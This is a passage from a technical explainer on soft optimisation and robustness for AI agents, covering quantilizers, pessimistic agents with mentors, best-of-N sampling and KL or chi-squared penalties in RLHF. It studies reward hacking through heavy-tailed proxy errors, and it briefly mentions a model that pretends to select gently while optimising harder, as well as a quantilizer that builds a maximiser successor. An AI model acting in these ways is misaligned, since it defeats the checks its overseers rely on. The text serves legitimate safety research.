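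A similar result holds for shifts measured by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose a crop's payoff rises by 3 for every centimetre of rain. If the true distribution of rainfall is within 2 centimetres of the grower's belief, her expected payoff is at most 6 lower than she thinks. In the worst case, rainfall is 2 centimetres lower in every season. With several inputs, the penalty is the radius of the allowed shift multiplied by a norm, or overall size, of the payoff's coefficients.

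The result is exact when the payoff is linear in the inputs and they can move without limit. If rainfall can't fall below zero or the payoff levels off, the penalty may overstate the true worst case. One advantage of the Wasserstein distance over KL divergence is that it allows shifts to outcomes the original belief gave zero probability. For the grower, that includes a season drier than any she thought possible.

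### When uncertainty raises an option's value

The same formula appears in the training of language models, where changing a sign turns caution into its opposite. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements and gives each answer a score, or reward. Training then increases the language model's average reward minus a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask what score to use when the reward r for an answer is uncertain.

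In one derivation, an adversary changes the distribution of the reward r to lower its average, with a penalty of θ for each nat of KL divergence from the original distribution. The steps are the same as for the crops, and the resulting score is −θ ln E[exp(−r/θ)], which is never above the average reward under the original distribution.

Their other derivation is Bayesian. It introduces an imaginary yes-or-no event, that an answer is "optimal", and assumes that this event has a probability of exp(r/θ), with rewards shifted so that the highest possible one is zero. When r is uncertain, the probability that the answer is optimal is the average, E[exp(r/θ)]. Bayes' rule then multiplies this by the probability that the earlier model would have given the answer. The result is the policy that KL-penalised training would produce if each answer had the score

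θ ln E[exp(r/θ)],

which is never below the average reward. If the bold crop's payoffs were uncertain rewards, its score at θ = 20 would be 18.0 by this formula and −1.4 by the adversary's, compared with an average of 14.

The sign comes from the assumption that the probability of being optimal grows exponentially with reward, not from Bayes' rule. Under that assumption, a chance of a high reward adds more than an equal chance of a low one takes away. Reversing the adversary's aim produces the same formula, with a helper who shifts probability towards high rewards and is penalised for doing so. A Bayesian who maximised expected reward minus the KL penalty would use the average reward and have no reason to favour or avoid uncertain answers. Hahami and colleagues themselves recommend the adversary's version for preventing a language model from exploiting errors in its reward model.

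They use that version to relate three existing rules for combining the scores of several reward models. Averaging the scores is the limit for very large θ, and taking the lowest score is the limit for very small θ. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average matches the full formula if the scores follow a bell curve. In one of their examples, eight of ten reward models rate an answer highly and two flag it. Suppose the eight give it 1 and the two give it 0. At θ = 1, the full formula gives about 0.70 and the variance rule gives 0.72. At θ = 0.05, the full formula gives 0.08, but the variance rule gives −0.8, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

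Even so, they recommend the variance rule as a default, because a handful of reward models is too few to estimate the distribution's full shape. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. They also assume for simplicity that the penalty for distorting rewards equals the penalty for departing from earlier behaviour, though it need not. And if all the reward models overrate an answer by the same amount, their scores for it will match, so none of these rules will penalise it.

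### Pessimism about whole world-models

A single belief distribution can hide the reason for an agent's doubt. Suppose the grower has two models of her climate. The first, with a weight of 0.8, puts the probability of a wet season at 0.95, and the second, with a weight of 0.2, puts it at 0.7. Their weighted average is her usual 0.9, so a maximiser plants the bold crop.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) propose a rule that keeps the models separate. The agent selects models in order of weight, starting with the most probable, until their total weight exceeds a chosen level β. It then finds the lowest value each course of action has under any selected model, and takes the course of action for which that value is highest. If β is 0.75, the grower selects only the wetter model and plants the bold crop, which is worth 17 under that model. If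 β is 0.9, she selects both. Under the drier model, the bold crop is worth 2 and the familiar one 9.4, so she plants the familiar one.

Evidence can make her bolder. Each wet season multiplies the odds for the wetter model by 0.95/0.7, or about 1.36. After three wet seasons in a row, the wetter model's weight is just over 0.9, so she drops the drier model and plants the bold crop. A single dry season then divides the odds by six, and she considers the drier model again.

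The set that Van Oosten and Wang construct also shrinks as evidence builds up, but without dropping models so abruptly. Their agent considers every way of reweighting its models within limits set by its aversion to ambiguity. If the grower lets no model's weight more than double, the drier model's weight can be at most 0.4, and her set of wet probabilities runs from 0.85 to 0.95. She still plants the bold crop, and would switch only if she let the drier model's weight rise by a factor of about two and a half.

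Cohen and Hutter apply their rule to an idealised agent that acts indefinitely in a world it doesn't fully know. Pessimism discourages the agent from trying new things, so it might never learn that a better course of action is safe. They therefore give it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random according to their weights, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero.

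They prove that the agent will eventually do at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event within a broad class, the probability that the agent never causes it before the mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the initial weight of the true model. The constant c compares that weight with the weight of a gloomy twin, which makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

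The proof depends on the twin, which makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens. Until then, any evidence against the twin counts equally against the true model. As long as the agent keeps the twin, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will choose another action or, if every action has a worst-case value of zero, ask the mentor. Unlucky observations could lower both models' weights enough for the agent to drop the twin, but the probability that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/k of its initial value is at most 1/k.

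The theorem can require extreme pessimism. If the true model starts with a weight of one half, and the twin with a thousandth of that, the agent needs a β of 0.999995 to avoid the event with 99% probability. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. This can raise w to nearly one at best, and it doesn't change c, because the mentor's experience can't distinguish the twin from the true model unless the event happens.

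Their guarantees also require the truth to be among the agent's models, so the agent can avoid misspecification only by considering an enormous range of models. That range must include the twin, so some model must be able to detect the event even if no designer could describe it. The mentor's policy must be among the agent's models of the mentor, and actual rewards must stay above some minimum greater than zero. Building an agent with so many models would take far too much computation, and the theorems don't establish how long the agent would take to match the mentor.

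Even an extremely pessimistic agent doesn't just copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. The mentor has often chosen heads, so choosing it more often doesn't set the kind of precedent that pessimism is meant to prevent. But the theorem doesn't distinguish between good and bad unprecedented events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing the first blackout may also avoid causing the first great improvement.

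## Sampling from the better options instead of taking the best

A pessimistic agent needs some account of how its model might be wrong, such as a set of distributions or a list of world-models. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed a rule that works without one. Her *quantilizer* needs only an estimate of each option's value, a reference policy and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It chooses in four steps:

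1. It takes the options that the reference policy might produce, with their probabilities.
2. It ranks them by estimated value.
3. It keeps options from the top of the ranking down until their probabilities add up to q, counting only part of the last one if necessary.
4. It picks one of the kept options at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has counted.

At q = 1 the agent follows the reference policy. As q approaches 0, it acts more like a maximiser limited to actions the reference policy might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, describes a system told to cure cancer that could lower cancer rates by making another terminal illness more common. People would hardly ever do that, so a quantilizer with a human reference policy is unlikely to do it either, even if the plan scores highly on its utility function.

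### The bound on unknown costs

Let D(a) be the probability of option a under the reference policy and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The kept probabilities add up to q, so the quantilizer divides them by q to make them add up to one. A fully kept option therefore has Q(a) = D(a)/q, a partly kept option has less, and a dropped one has zero. For every option,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now take any cost c(a) that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the options gives

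Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

The expected harm from using the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from using the reference policy. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is, or that it exists. The expected harm is at most ten times that of the reference policy when q = 0.1, and at most a hundred times when q = 0.01.

In Gans's example of a language model with three possible answers, the proxy ranks C first, then A, then B, though C has the lowest true value.

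| q | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

If giving answer C costs 1 and the other answers cost nothing, the expected cost doubles from 0.02 under the reference policy to 0.04 at q = 0.5, the maximum the bound allows. For other costs the bound can be very loose. Suppose the cost is the shortfall from the best possible true value, 0.9. The reference policy's average shortfall is 0.157, so the bound at q = 0.5 is 0.314, but the actual average is 0.02.

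The best choice here is q = 0.51, and any q below about 0.064 does worse than the reference policy. A designer can't work out either number from the bound, because both depend on the true value of C.

It also gives little protection if the reference policy sometimes does something terrible. Suppose a person in the agent's position would cause a disaster once in a million choices. If the disastrous option has the highest estimated value, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 will cause a disaster once in a thousand choices.

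### In what sense the rule is optimal

Suppose a designer requires that the expected value of every possible cost be at most 1/q times what it is under the reference policy. One possible cost is 1 for a particular option and 0 for all the others, so no option can be more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible within those caps by giving the top-ranked option as much probability as its cap allows, then the next one, until no probability is left.

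The quantilizer still maximises the proxy score. At q = 0.5, a policy that gave answer A 98% of the time and B 2% would respect the same caps and have a higher average true value than the quantilizer (0.894 against 0.88). But its average proxy score would be slightly lower (0.617 against 0.621).

A quantilizer chooses at random among the top options because any single option might carry all the hidden harm. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to produce any of 10,000 options, and their hidden harm averages 1. One option could then have a harm of 10,000 and the rest none. An agent that distrusts the top of its ranking and always takes the option at the 99th percentile, here the hundredth, might take the harmful one every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it at most one time in a hundred, so the average harm is at most 100. If the agent knew how its errors were distributed,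 it could work out the best percentile and would not need to randomise.

Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, points out in *When to use quantilization* that penalising unusual options doesn't solve this problem if the agent still chooses a single one. When options vary continuously, each exact option has zero probability under the reference policy, and the loss from always choosing one has no limit.

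### Hidden benefits as well as hidden costs

The guarantee becomes weaker if the designer has also left out some benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats an option's true value as its proxy score plus a hidden part. The paper assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k under the reference policy, because people may forget to mention something important when they write down an objective but usually take care of it in what they do. The rule with the best guarantee then depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be.

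| Hidden part of an option's value | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Limited benefit, unlimited harm | Quantilizing |
| Unlimited benefit, limited harm | Following the reference policy or maximising, depending on the numbers |
| No limit in either direction | Following the reference policy |

Large hidden benefits can mask large harms in the average. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden effect of +1,000 and half −1,000. The reference policy averages zero, so k is zero and ordinary behaviour looks harmless. But if the harmful actions also have the higher proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will keep only the harmful half and lose 1,000 every time. If the scores are unrelated to the hidden effects, the effects will still cancel on average. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses of quantilizers.

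Carey thinks a fully autonomous AI could do astronomical good or harm, so imitation is the only rule with a guarantee. A quantilizer might suit some narrower tasks, if a modest improvement on human performance is enough and people have expressed everything important in either the objective or their own behaviour. Carey leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

The assumption about k can also fail without anyone noticing. The discussion of *When to use quantilization* gives the example of a school that wants a good teacher and picks one at random from those whose pupils score above some threshold. This works if only a few of the scores are inflated. If every teacher teaches to the test as much as possible, the average gap between scores and true performance may be very large, and the bound multiplies it by 1/q.

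### How hard to select

If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least

(average proxy score of the kept options) − k/q.

A smaller q raises the first term but makes the second one worse. Suppose the reference policy's options have proxy scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The kept options have an average score of 1 − q/2, and the guarantee is highest at q = √(2k). If the average hidden cost, k, is 0.02, the best q is 0.2, which guarantees 0.8, compared with 0.48 for the reference policy. If k is 0.005, the agent can be more selective, and q = 0.1 guarantees 0.9. If k is 0.5 or more, the agent should follow the reference policy.

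To use this formula, someone has to know k. Jeremy Gillen, in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes to derive the strength of selection from something that a designer can measure. The method has three inputs:

- a reference policy, such as a model of how people act;
- a learned probability distribution over utility functions, which gives a range of plausible true values for every option;
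- a bound on how badly that distribution predicts true values, averaged over the reference policy.

The third input comes from examples that the designer kept out of training. The loss on each example is large if the learned distribution gave a low probability to the value that people actually assigned. If the examples come from the same distribution as the reference policy's options, standard statistics turns the average loss into an upper limit on the expected loss that very probably holds. Such limits can be far above the true value. Gillen cites a theoretical limit of about 16% on the error rate of a program that reads handwritten digits, when the actual rate was about 1.8%.

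After a suitable shift the loss is never negative, so it obeys the same rule as any other cost. A policy that makes no option more than 1/q times as likely can raise the average loss by at most that factor. The agent considers every utility function V that is compatible with this limit, and chooses the policy P that solves

max over P, min over V, of E<sub>P</sub>[V].

More selective policies have a smaller q, so more utility functions remain possible, including worse ones. Suppose the estimates follow bell curves with equal spreads, and the average loss under the reference policy is at most 0.5. True values can then lie about one standard deviation below the estimates at q = 1, but about 3.2 standard deviations below at q = 0.1. The agent becomes more selective only as long as the gain in estimated value is greater than the increase in possible error.

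### Why the very top options sometimes drop out

The solution to Gillen's problem is often a quantilizer, but it sometimes leaves out the highest-rated options, depending on how the designer measures error. If the limit is on the average error in units of value, as in Taylor's version, an adversary uses up as much of the limit by lowering the value of a well-understood option by 1 as by doing the same to a poorly understood one. The agent then has no reason to avoid the highest-rated options in particular.

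Gillen's limit is on the probability of the true value, so the adversary can lower an option's value further when that value is more uncertain. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the adversary lowers each option in proportion to the square of its standard deviation. For example, one option might have an estimate of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and another an estimate of 12 and a standard deviation of 3. If the adversary takes 0.5 off the first, it takes 4.5 off the second, leaving values of 9.5 and 7.5. A commenter argued that the solution is therefore still a rescaled piece of the reference policy, in which every option gets either its full cap or nothing, except any at the cutoff. Gillen agreed, and described it as something like quantilizing by these lowered values.

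Another commenter objected that almost any way of regularising a policy is optimal for some worst-case problem, a worry that the lasso also raises. Gillen answered that this problem is the one designers actually face, and that its limit is measurable instead of guessed. The answer is fair as far as the measurement reaches. Gillen is open about where it stops:

- The limit conveys little about situations that never occur under the reference policy, or about outcomes too complicated for people to evaluate.
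- Strong selection requires very accurate knowledge of what people value. Until designers have it, the method will make an agent less capable, and they will have an incentive to bypass it.
- The shift that keeps losses from being negative can make the limit much too loose when the learned distribution is confident.
- Solving the max–min problem takes a lot of computation, and Gillen has done it only for toy examples.
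- A model trained to select gently might learn to pretend, and select harder than it appears to.

### Where the reference policy comes from

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker, AI alignment researchers, consider an AI that is supposed to make diamonds and chooses plans by their ratings. They ask what reference policy a quantilizer would use and where the threshold should be. They also ask whether, if the reference policy drew plans uniformly at random, any threshold would select plans that make many real diamonds.

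Gillen replies that the reference policy should imitate people, or at least produce plans whose results people can evaluate, and that the measured limit on error sets the threshold. A suitable threshold exists if the utility function is known well enough. Gillen accepts that it would have to be known very well if plans were drawn uniformly, because so few of them make any diamonds that the agent would have to select extremely strongly. The reply is stronger on the threshold than on the reference policy, because it assumes that some trustworthy policy already produces useful plans reasonably often.

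*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers sampling from a language model trained on human writing and asked to act as a good and capable person. A single answer from it is about as safe and as useful as a person's. The model is unlikely to seize power or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Selecting the best of many answers makes both outcomes more likely. The model might imitate a brilliant biologist on the best day of their career, or a deceptive AI posing as one.

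The number of samples needed also rises quickly with the amount of selection. Selecting the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples but supplies only log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so ten bits take about a thousand samples and thirty bits about a billion. A commenter replied that a quantilizer was never meant to be safer than its reference policy, but that it should be safer than a system that doesn't start from human behaviour when the reference policy is safe and the task needs little selection.

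A quantilizer may gain little from its highest-rated options even if it can draw enough samples. The *AISC team report* shows that when options vary along many dimensions, nearly all the options above a threshold can be close to that threshold. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99% of the volume is in the outer 5% of the radius. If the best option is at the centre and the reference policy spreads its choices evenly through the ball, a quantilizer will almost always pick something near the edge.

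Designers must also decide whether the agent should sample policies or states. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent with many actions, only one of which leads to a good state, worth almost 1. All the others lead to a state that is worth nothing but where a fault reports a reward of 1. Sampling among high-reward policies achieves little, because nearly all of them lead to the faulty state. If there were a hundred actions, a reference policy that chose uniformly among them would itself end up there 99% of the time. An agent that sampled evenly between the two high-reward states, and went to the one it drew, would reach the good one half the time.

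### Taking the best of N samples

A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw N answers from a language model and return the one that a reward model scores highest. This procedure, called *best-of-N*, makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is in a single draw. With N = 10, the model in Gans's example gives answer C about 18% of the time, close to the 20% that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would give.

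Best-of-N has the same weakness as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) traces it to reward models that are accurate only on typical answers. Earlier work kept the distribution of chosen answers close to the original model's. The newer method instead subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers whose reward is uncertain. In the three-answer case, C scores only 0.02 higher than A, so A would rank first if the penalty lowered C's score by more than 0.02 relative to A's. Drawing more samples would then push the average true value towards 0.9 instead of 0.4. This works only if the uncertainty measure identifies C's reward as uncertain.

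### Repeated choices

A guarantee for one choice doesn't carry over to a long series of choices. Suppose a grower tosses a coin each day to decide which of two wells to draw water from. The near well runs dry, causing serious harm, only if she uses it ten days in a row, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening over ten days. An agent takes over, with her coin toss as its reference policy, and quantilizes each day's choice with q = 0.5. It ranks the near well first because the walk is shorter, so it uses that well every day and drains it. No single choice became more than twice as likely, but doubling the chance on each of ten days made draining the well 1,024 times as likely, and therefore certain.

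If the total cost were the sum of a separate cost for each day, it could at most double. The danger comes from costs that depend on a combination of choices.

The agent can avoid it by quantilizing whole ten-day plans instead of single days. At q = 0.5, it then has only a 1 in 512 chance of choosing the plan that drains the well. But an agent usually can't fix a long plan in advance, because it has to react to events. Gillen therefore suggests drawing the plan one action at a time, with probabilities that depend on the actions so far. If the agent ranks plans by how often they use the near well, it goes there on the first day about 62% of the time. A commenter doubted that agents could split up realistic plans exactly in this way. Gillen agreed that this might be hard and hoped that approximations would preserve most of the guarantee, but had not yet worked on it.

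Protecting a long plan also leaves little room for improvement at each step. With q = 0.001 for a plan of a hundred steps, the allowed factor of 1,000 comes to about 1.07 per step, equivalent to q = 0.93 for each choice. An agent could select harder at a few important steps, but it would then have to follow the reference policy closely at the others.

### Building a maximiser

An agent that settles for a good result might get one by building a maximiser to do the work. MIRI argues that maximising may be an excellent way to reach a threshold but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If building a maximiser would be bizarre under the reference policy, a quantilizer will avoid it, even though the maximiser would score highly.

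The amount of protection this gives depends on how bizarre the step is. If people in the agent's position would build a maximiser once in 10,000 choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could build one as often as once in ten. At that rate, the chance that it builds at least one in ten independent choices is about 65%, and a maximiser may keep running once it exists.

Gillen agrees that a quantilizer may replace itself with a maximiser or build one as its successor, and tentatively suggests penalising policies that gain much more power than one would expect a quantilizer to have. A commenter disagreed that the problem is inherent and mentioned then-unpublished work by Alex Appel. According to that work, quantilizing agents can be stable, meaning that they have no reason to change how they choose.

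## Penalising departure from a reference policy

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any option can become than it is under the reference policy. A looser rule lets any option become more likely, but charges the agent for the change. The agent chooses its policy P to maximise

E<sub>P</sub>[U] − β KL(P‖P₀),

where U is the proxy, P₀ is the reference policy, and β is the price of one nat of departure. A high price keeps the agent close to the reference policy, and a low one makes it act more like a maximiser. In RLHF, U is the score from the reward model and P₀ is usually the language model as it was before this training. Marklund and colleagues' agent has the same objective in a different form, with an optimisation pressure of 1/β.

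### The solution

The best policy has a simple formula, which takes three steps to derive:

1. Define a policy P\*(x) = P₀(x) exp(U(x)/β) / Z. Here Z is the average of exp(U/β) under P₀, which makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(x) = β ln[P\*(x)/P₀(x)] + β ln Z.
3. Putting this expression for U into the objective cancels P₀ and leaves β ln Z − β KL(P‖P\*).

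The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when P and P\* are identical, so P\* is the best policy. The agent keeps the reference policy's options but multiplies the probability of each by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The adversary in multiplier preferences reweighted the grower's beliefs in the same way but with the sign reversed, moving probability towards bad outcomes.

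When one option's proxy score exceeds another's by β, its odds over the other rise by a factor of about 2.7. In Gans's example of three possible answers, C scores only 0.02 higher than A, and the reference policy gives A 24.5 times as often as C.

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL divergence (nats) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
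| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.005 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.55 |

At β = 0.02, the odds of C over A are 2.7 times the original odds, but A is still nine times as likely. At β = 0.005, they are 55 times the original odds, and C becomes the usual answer. The average true value is highest, at 0.86, when β is about 0.035.

The penalty also gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer does about harms nobody has thought of. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) nats from its reference policy. At one nat, q is 0.37, and a disaster that happens once in a million choices under the reference policy happens at most 2.7 times in a million. An agent limited only to a KL divergence of one nat can raise the chance of the same disaster to almost one in ten. KL divergence is an average over everything the agent does, so a huge increase in the probability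 of one rare option may add little to it.

### Which errors the penalty guards against

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that an agent with this objective is also playing a game. An adversary looks at the agent's policy and subtracts an amount Δ(x) from the score of each option. A negative Δ(x) raises the score. The adversary may choose any changes that satisfy

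Σ P₀(x) exp(Δ(x)/β) ≤ 1.

The adversary's most damaging choice is Δ(x) = β ln[P(x)/P₀(x)], which lowers the scores of options the agent has made more likely and raises the scores of those it has made less likely. The average reduction under the agent's policy is β KL(P‖P₀), which equals the penalty. Maximising the penalised score is therefore the same as maximising the worst score the adversary can produce.

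The adversary responds to the best policy by making all the options score the same. In the three-answer example with β = 0.02, it lowers A by 0.012 and C by 0.032 and raises B by 0.128, so every answer scores 0.608. The agent then can't gain by changing its mixture of answers.

If the proxy's real errors satisfy the adversary's constraint, the average true value is at least the penalised score. The proxy overrates C by 0.24 and underrates the other two answers. At β = 0.1 these errors satisfy the constraint, which guarantees an average true value of at least 0.57. The actual value is 0.82. At β = 0.005 the errors are far outside the constraint, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and the average true value is 0.55, below the penalised score of 0.62.

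As with the lasso, the game justifies the penalty only if real proxies make errors of this kind. Under the constraint, the proxy can overrate an option with reference probability p by at most β ln(1/p), which is about 14β for a one-in-a-million option and 28β for a one-in-a-trillion option. The KL penalty therefore suits a proxy whose errors grow slowly as options become rarer, and it can fail badly when the errors grow quickly.

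### Heavy-tailed scores

Suppose the reference policy reaches a proxy score of 10<sup>6</sup> with probability 10<sup>−12</sup>. A new policy raises that probability to 10<sup>−3</sup> and otherwise behaves as before. Its mean score is about 1,000 points higher, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.02 nats. The divergence is about 10<sup>−3</sup> × ln(10<sup>9</sup>), or 0.021, minus 0.001 because every other outcome has become slightly less likely.

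Kwa and colleagues prove that an agent can always do this when its scores have a heavy tail under the reference policy, by which they mean a tail that falls more slowly than any exponential. For any target, however high, and any KL budget above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. To construct it, let F(t) be the probability that the reference policy scores above t, and raise that probability to c/t. The mean rises by about c or more, because the agent now scores above t a fraction c/t of the time. The cost is roughly

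(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / F(t)].

As t grows, the fraction c/t shrinks in proportion. If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls towards zero. The table shows the cost in nats of raising the mean by about 1 or more in this way.

| Threshold t | F(t) falls as 1/t² | F(t) falls exponentially | Scores follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 | 50 |
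| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 500 |

With bell-curve scores, the agent gains more by shifting the whole curve than by chasing extreme values, and 0.02 nats can raise the mean by at most 0.2 standard deviations. This limit explains why the heavy-tailed case is so bad. If true value has a light tail, a policy within 0.02 nats of the reference policy has almost the same average true value, so nearly all of the 1,000 points must be error. The argument doesn't assume that error and true value are independent. It carries over to language models because they build answers one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text.

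Raising β doesn't solve the problem. For a heavy-tailed score, the average Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite for every β, so the agent can always find a better policy. If the highest possible score is 10<sup>6</sup> and the other scores are small, a best policy exists, but it gives most of its probability to the top-scoring option unless β is above about 36,000. With β that high, ordinary differences in score have almost no effect on the policy, since a lead of 10 points raises an option's odds by about 0.03%.

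The conclusion reverses when error is light-tailed and independent of true value. If the proxy is U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error, the factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the agent gets as much true value as if it had optimised V directly. If V follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, its average is 1/β, however noisy the proxy. The argument fails when X has a heavy tail, because the average of exp(X/β) is then infinite. It also fails when error depends on true value. Kwa and colleagues suggest this is why training can reduce true value even when the tails look light.

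They don't expect every heavy-tailed proxy to cause a catastrophe. Many policies score well on the penalised objective, and in training the score and the KL divergence may well both keep growing, which could allow true value to grow too. They are more worried about systems that hold KL divergence at a fixed target, as some training methods do. Once the score is high, such a system can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and stay at the target by letting the quality of its other answers fall.

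The reward models tested appeared to have light tails. A search for token sequences with very high rewards found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the language model's probability of producing it was around e<sup>−1340</sup>. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the language model and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible sequences, so it can't rule out more exploitable ones.

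A designer could also cap the scores, since a bounded score can't have a heavy tail. The cap is harmless only if very high and very low scores carry no real information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. If its reward stopped falling after a moderate loss, the agent would have no reason to avoid an enormous one.

### Penalties that respond to rare options

Another remedy is to measure departure in a way that gives more weight to large changes. Let w(x) = P(x)/P₀(x) be the number of times more likely the agent makes option x. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average squared distance of w from 1 under the reference policy:

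χ²(P‖P₀) = E<sub>P₀</sub>[(w − 1)²] = E<sub>P₀</sub>[w²] − 1.

In the example with a score of 10<sup>6</sup>, the agent makes an option of probability 10<sup>−12</sup> a billion times more likely. Squaring a billion gives 10<sup>18</sup>, and multiplying by the option's original probability gives 10<sup>6</sup>, which is what this option alone contributes to the average. The χ² divergence is therefore about a million, while the KL divergence is 0.02.

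If the agent maximises E<sub>P</sub>[U] − (β/2) χ²(P‖P₀), its best policy is

w(x) = max{0, (U(x) − t) / β},

where t is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. The agent drops options that score below t and makes the others more likely in proportion to their lead over t. When scores span a range R, no option becomes more than 1 + R/β times as likely, whereas under a KL penalty the factor can approach exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are 11 and about 22,000. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove limits of the same form for a penalty that adds the two divergences together, which lets them train a language model directly on people's comparisons.

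For the three possible answers, the average true values are:

| β | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 0.005 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

A designer who could find the best β for each penalty would gain little by switching to χ², since the highest averages are 0.86 and 0.88. The advantage of χ² is that it leaves more room for error in choosing β. The agent does worse than the reference policy once β is below about 0.008 with a KL penalty, but only below about 0.0014 with a χ² penalty.

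In an example from Huang and colleagues, the KL penalty doesn't work well at any weight β. Half of the time, the reference policy takes a safe action with reward 0.5. Two other actions are rare, with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. The remaining action is common and also has reward 0. With n = 100, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare action appears in the data, and the reward model may then give its top score to the wrong one. If it does, a KL-penalised agent with β = 0.1 takes the wrong action about 60% of the time and averages a reward of 0.20. With a χ² penalty at the same β, the agent takes that action 3% of the time and averages 0.48. Even with the best β for each penalty, the average is about 0.42 for KL and 0.49 for χ². A low β lets the KL-penalised agent follow the wrong score, while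 a high β keeps it taking the common action with no reward.

KL and χ² belong to a larger family of measures, the *Rényi divergences*, which have an order α above 1:

D<sub>α</sub>(P‖P₀) = [1/(α − 1)] × ln E<sub>P₀</sub>[w<sup>α</sup>].

As α approaches 1, D<sub>α</sub> becomes KL divergence. At α = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), which is 13.8 nats in the example with a score of 10<sup>6</sup>. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest w. Limiting that quantity caps how much more likely any option can become, which is the quantilizer's constraint. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy under a limit on D<sub>α</sub>. In that policy, w is proportional to (U − t)<sup>1/(α − 1)</sup> for scores above a threshold t and zero below it, unless the limit is loose enough for the agent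 to choose only top-scoring options. When α is large, the exponent is close to zero, so the agent makes all the options it keeps more likely by nearly the same factor, as a quantilizer does.

### What these guarantees assume

The χ² divergence has a direct connection with the proxy's error. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show that the average error under a new policy is at most

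√(1 + χ²) × (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution).

The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the new average, written as the average of w times the error under the old distribution. Suppose the score of 10<sup>6</sup> is pure error and the proxy is otherwise exact. Its root-mean-square error under the reference policy is only 1, so it would look like a decent proxy. After the agent raises the option's probability to 10<sup>−3</sup>, the inequality allows an average error of up to √(10<sup>6</sup>) × 1 = 1,000, which is exactly the error that occurs. To use the inequality, a designer would have to know the root-mean-square error, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between pairs of answers usually don't reveal it.

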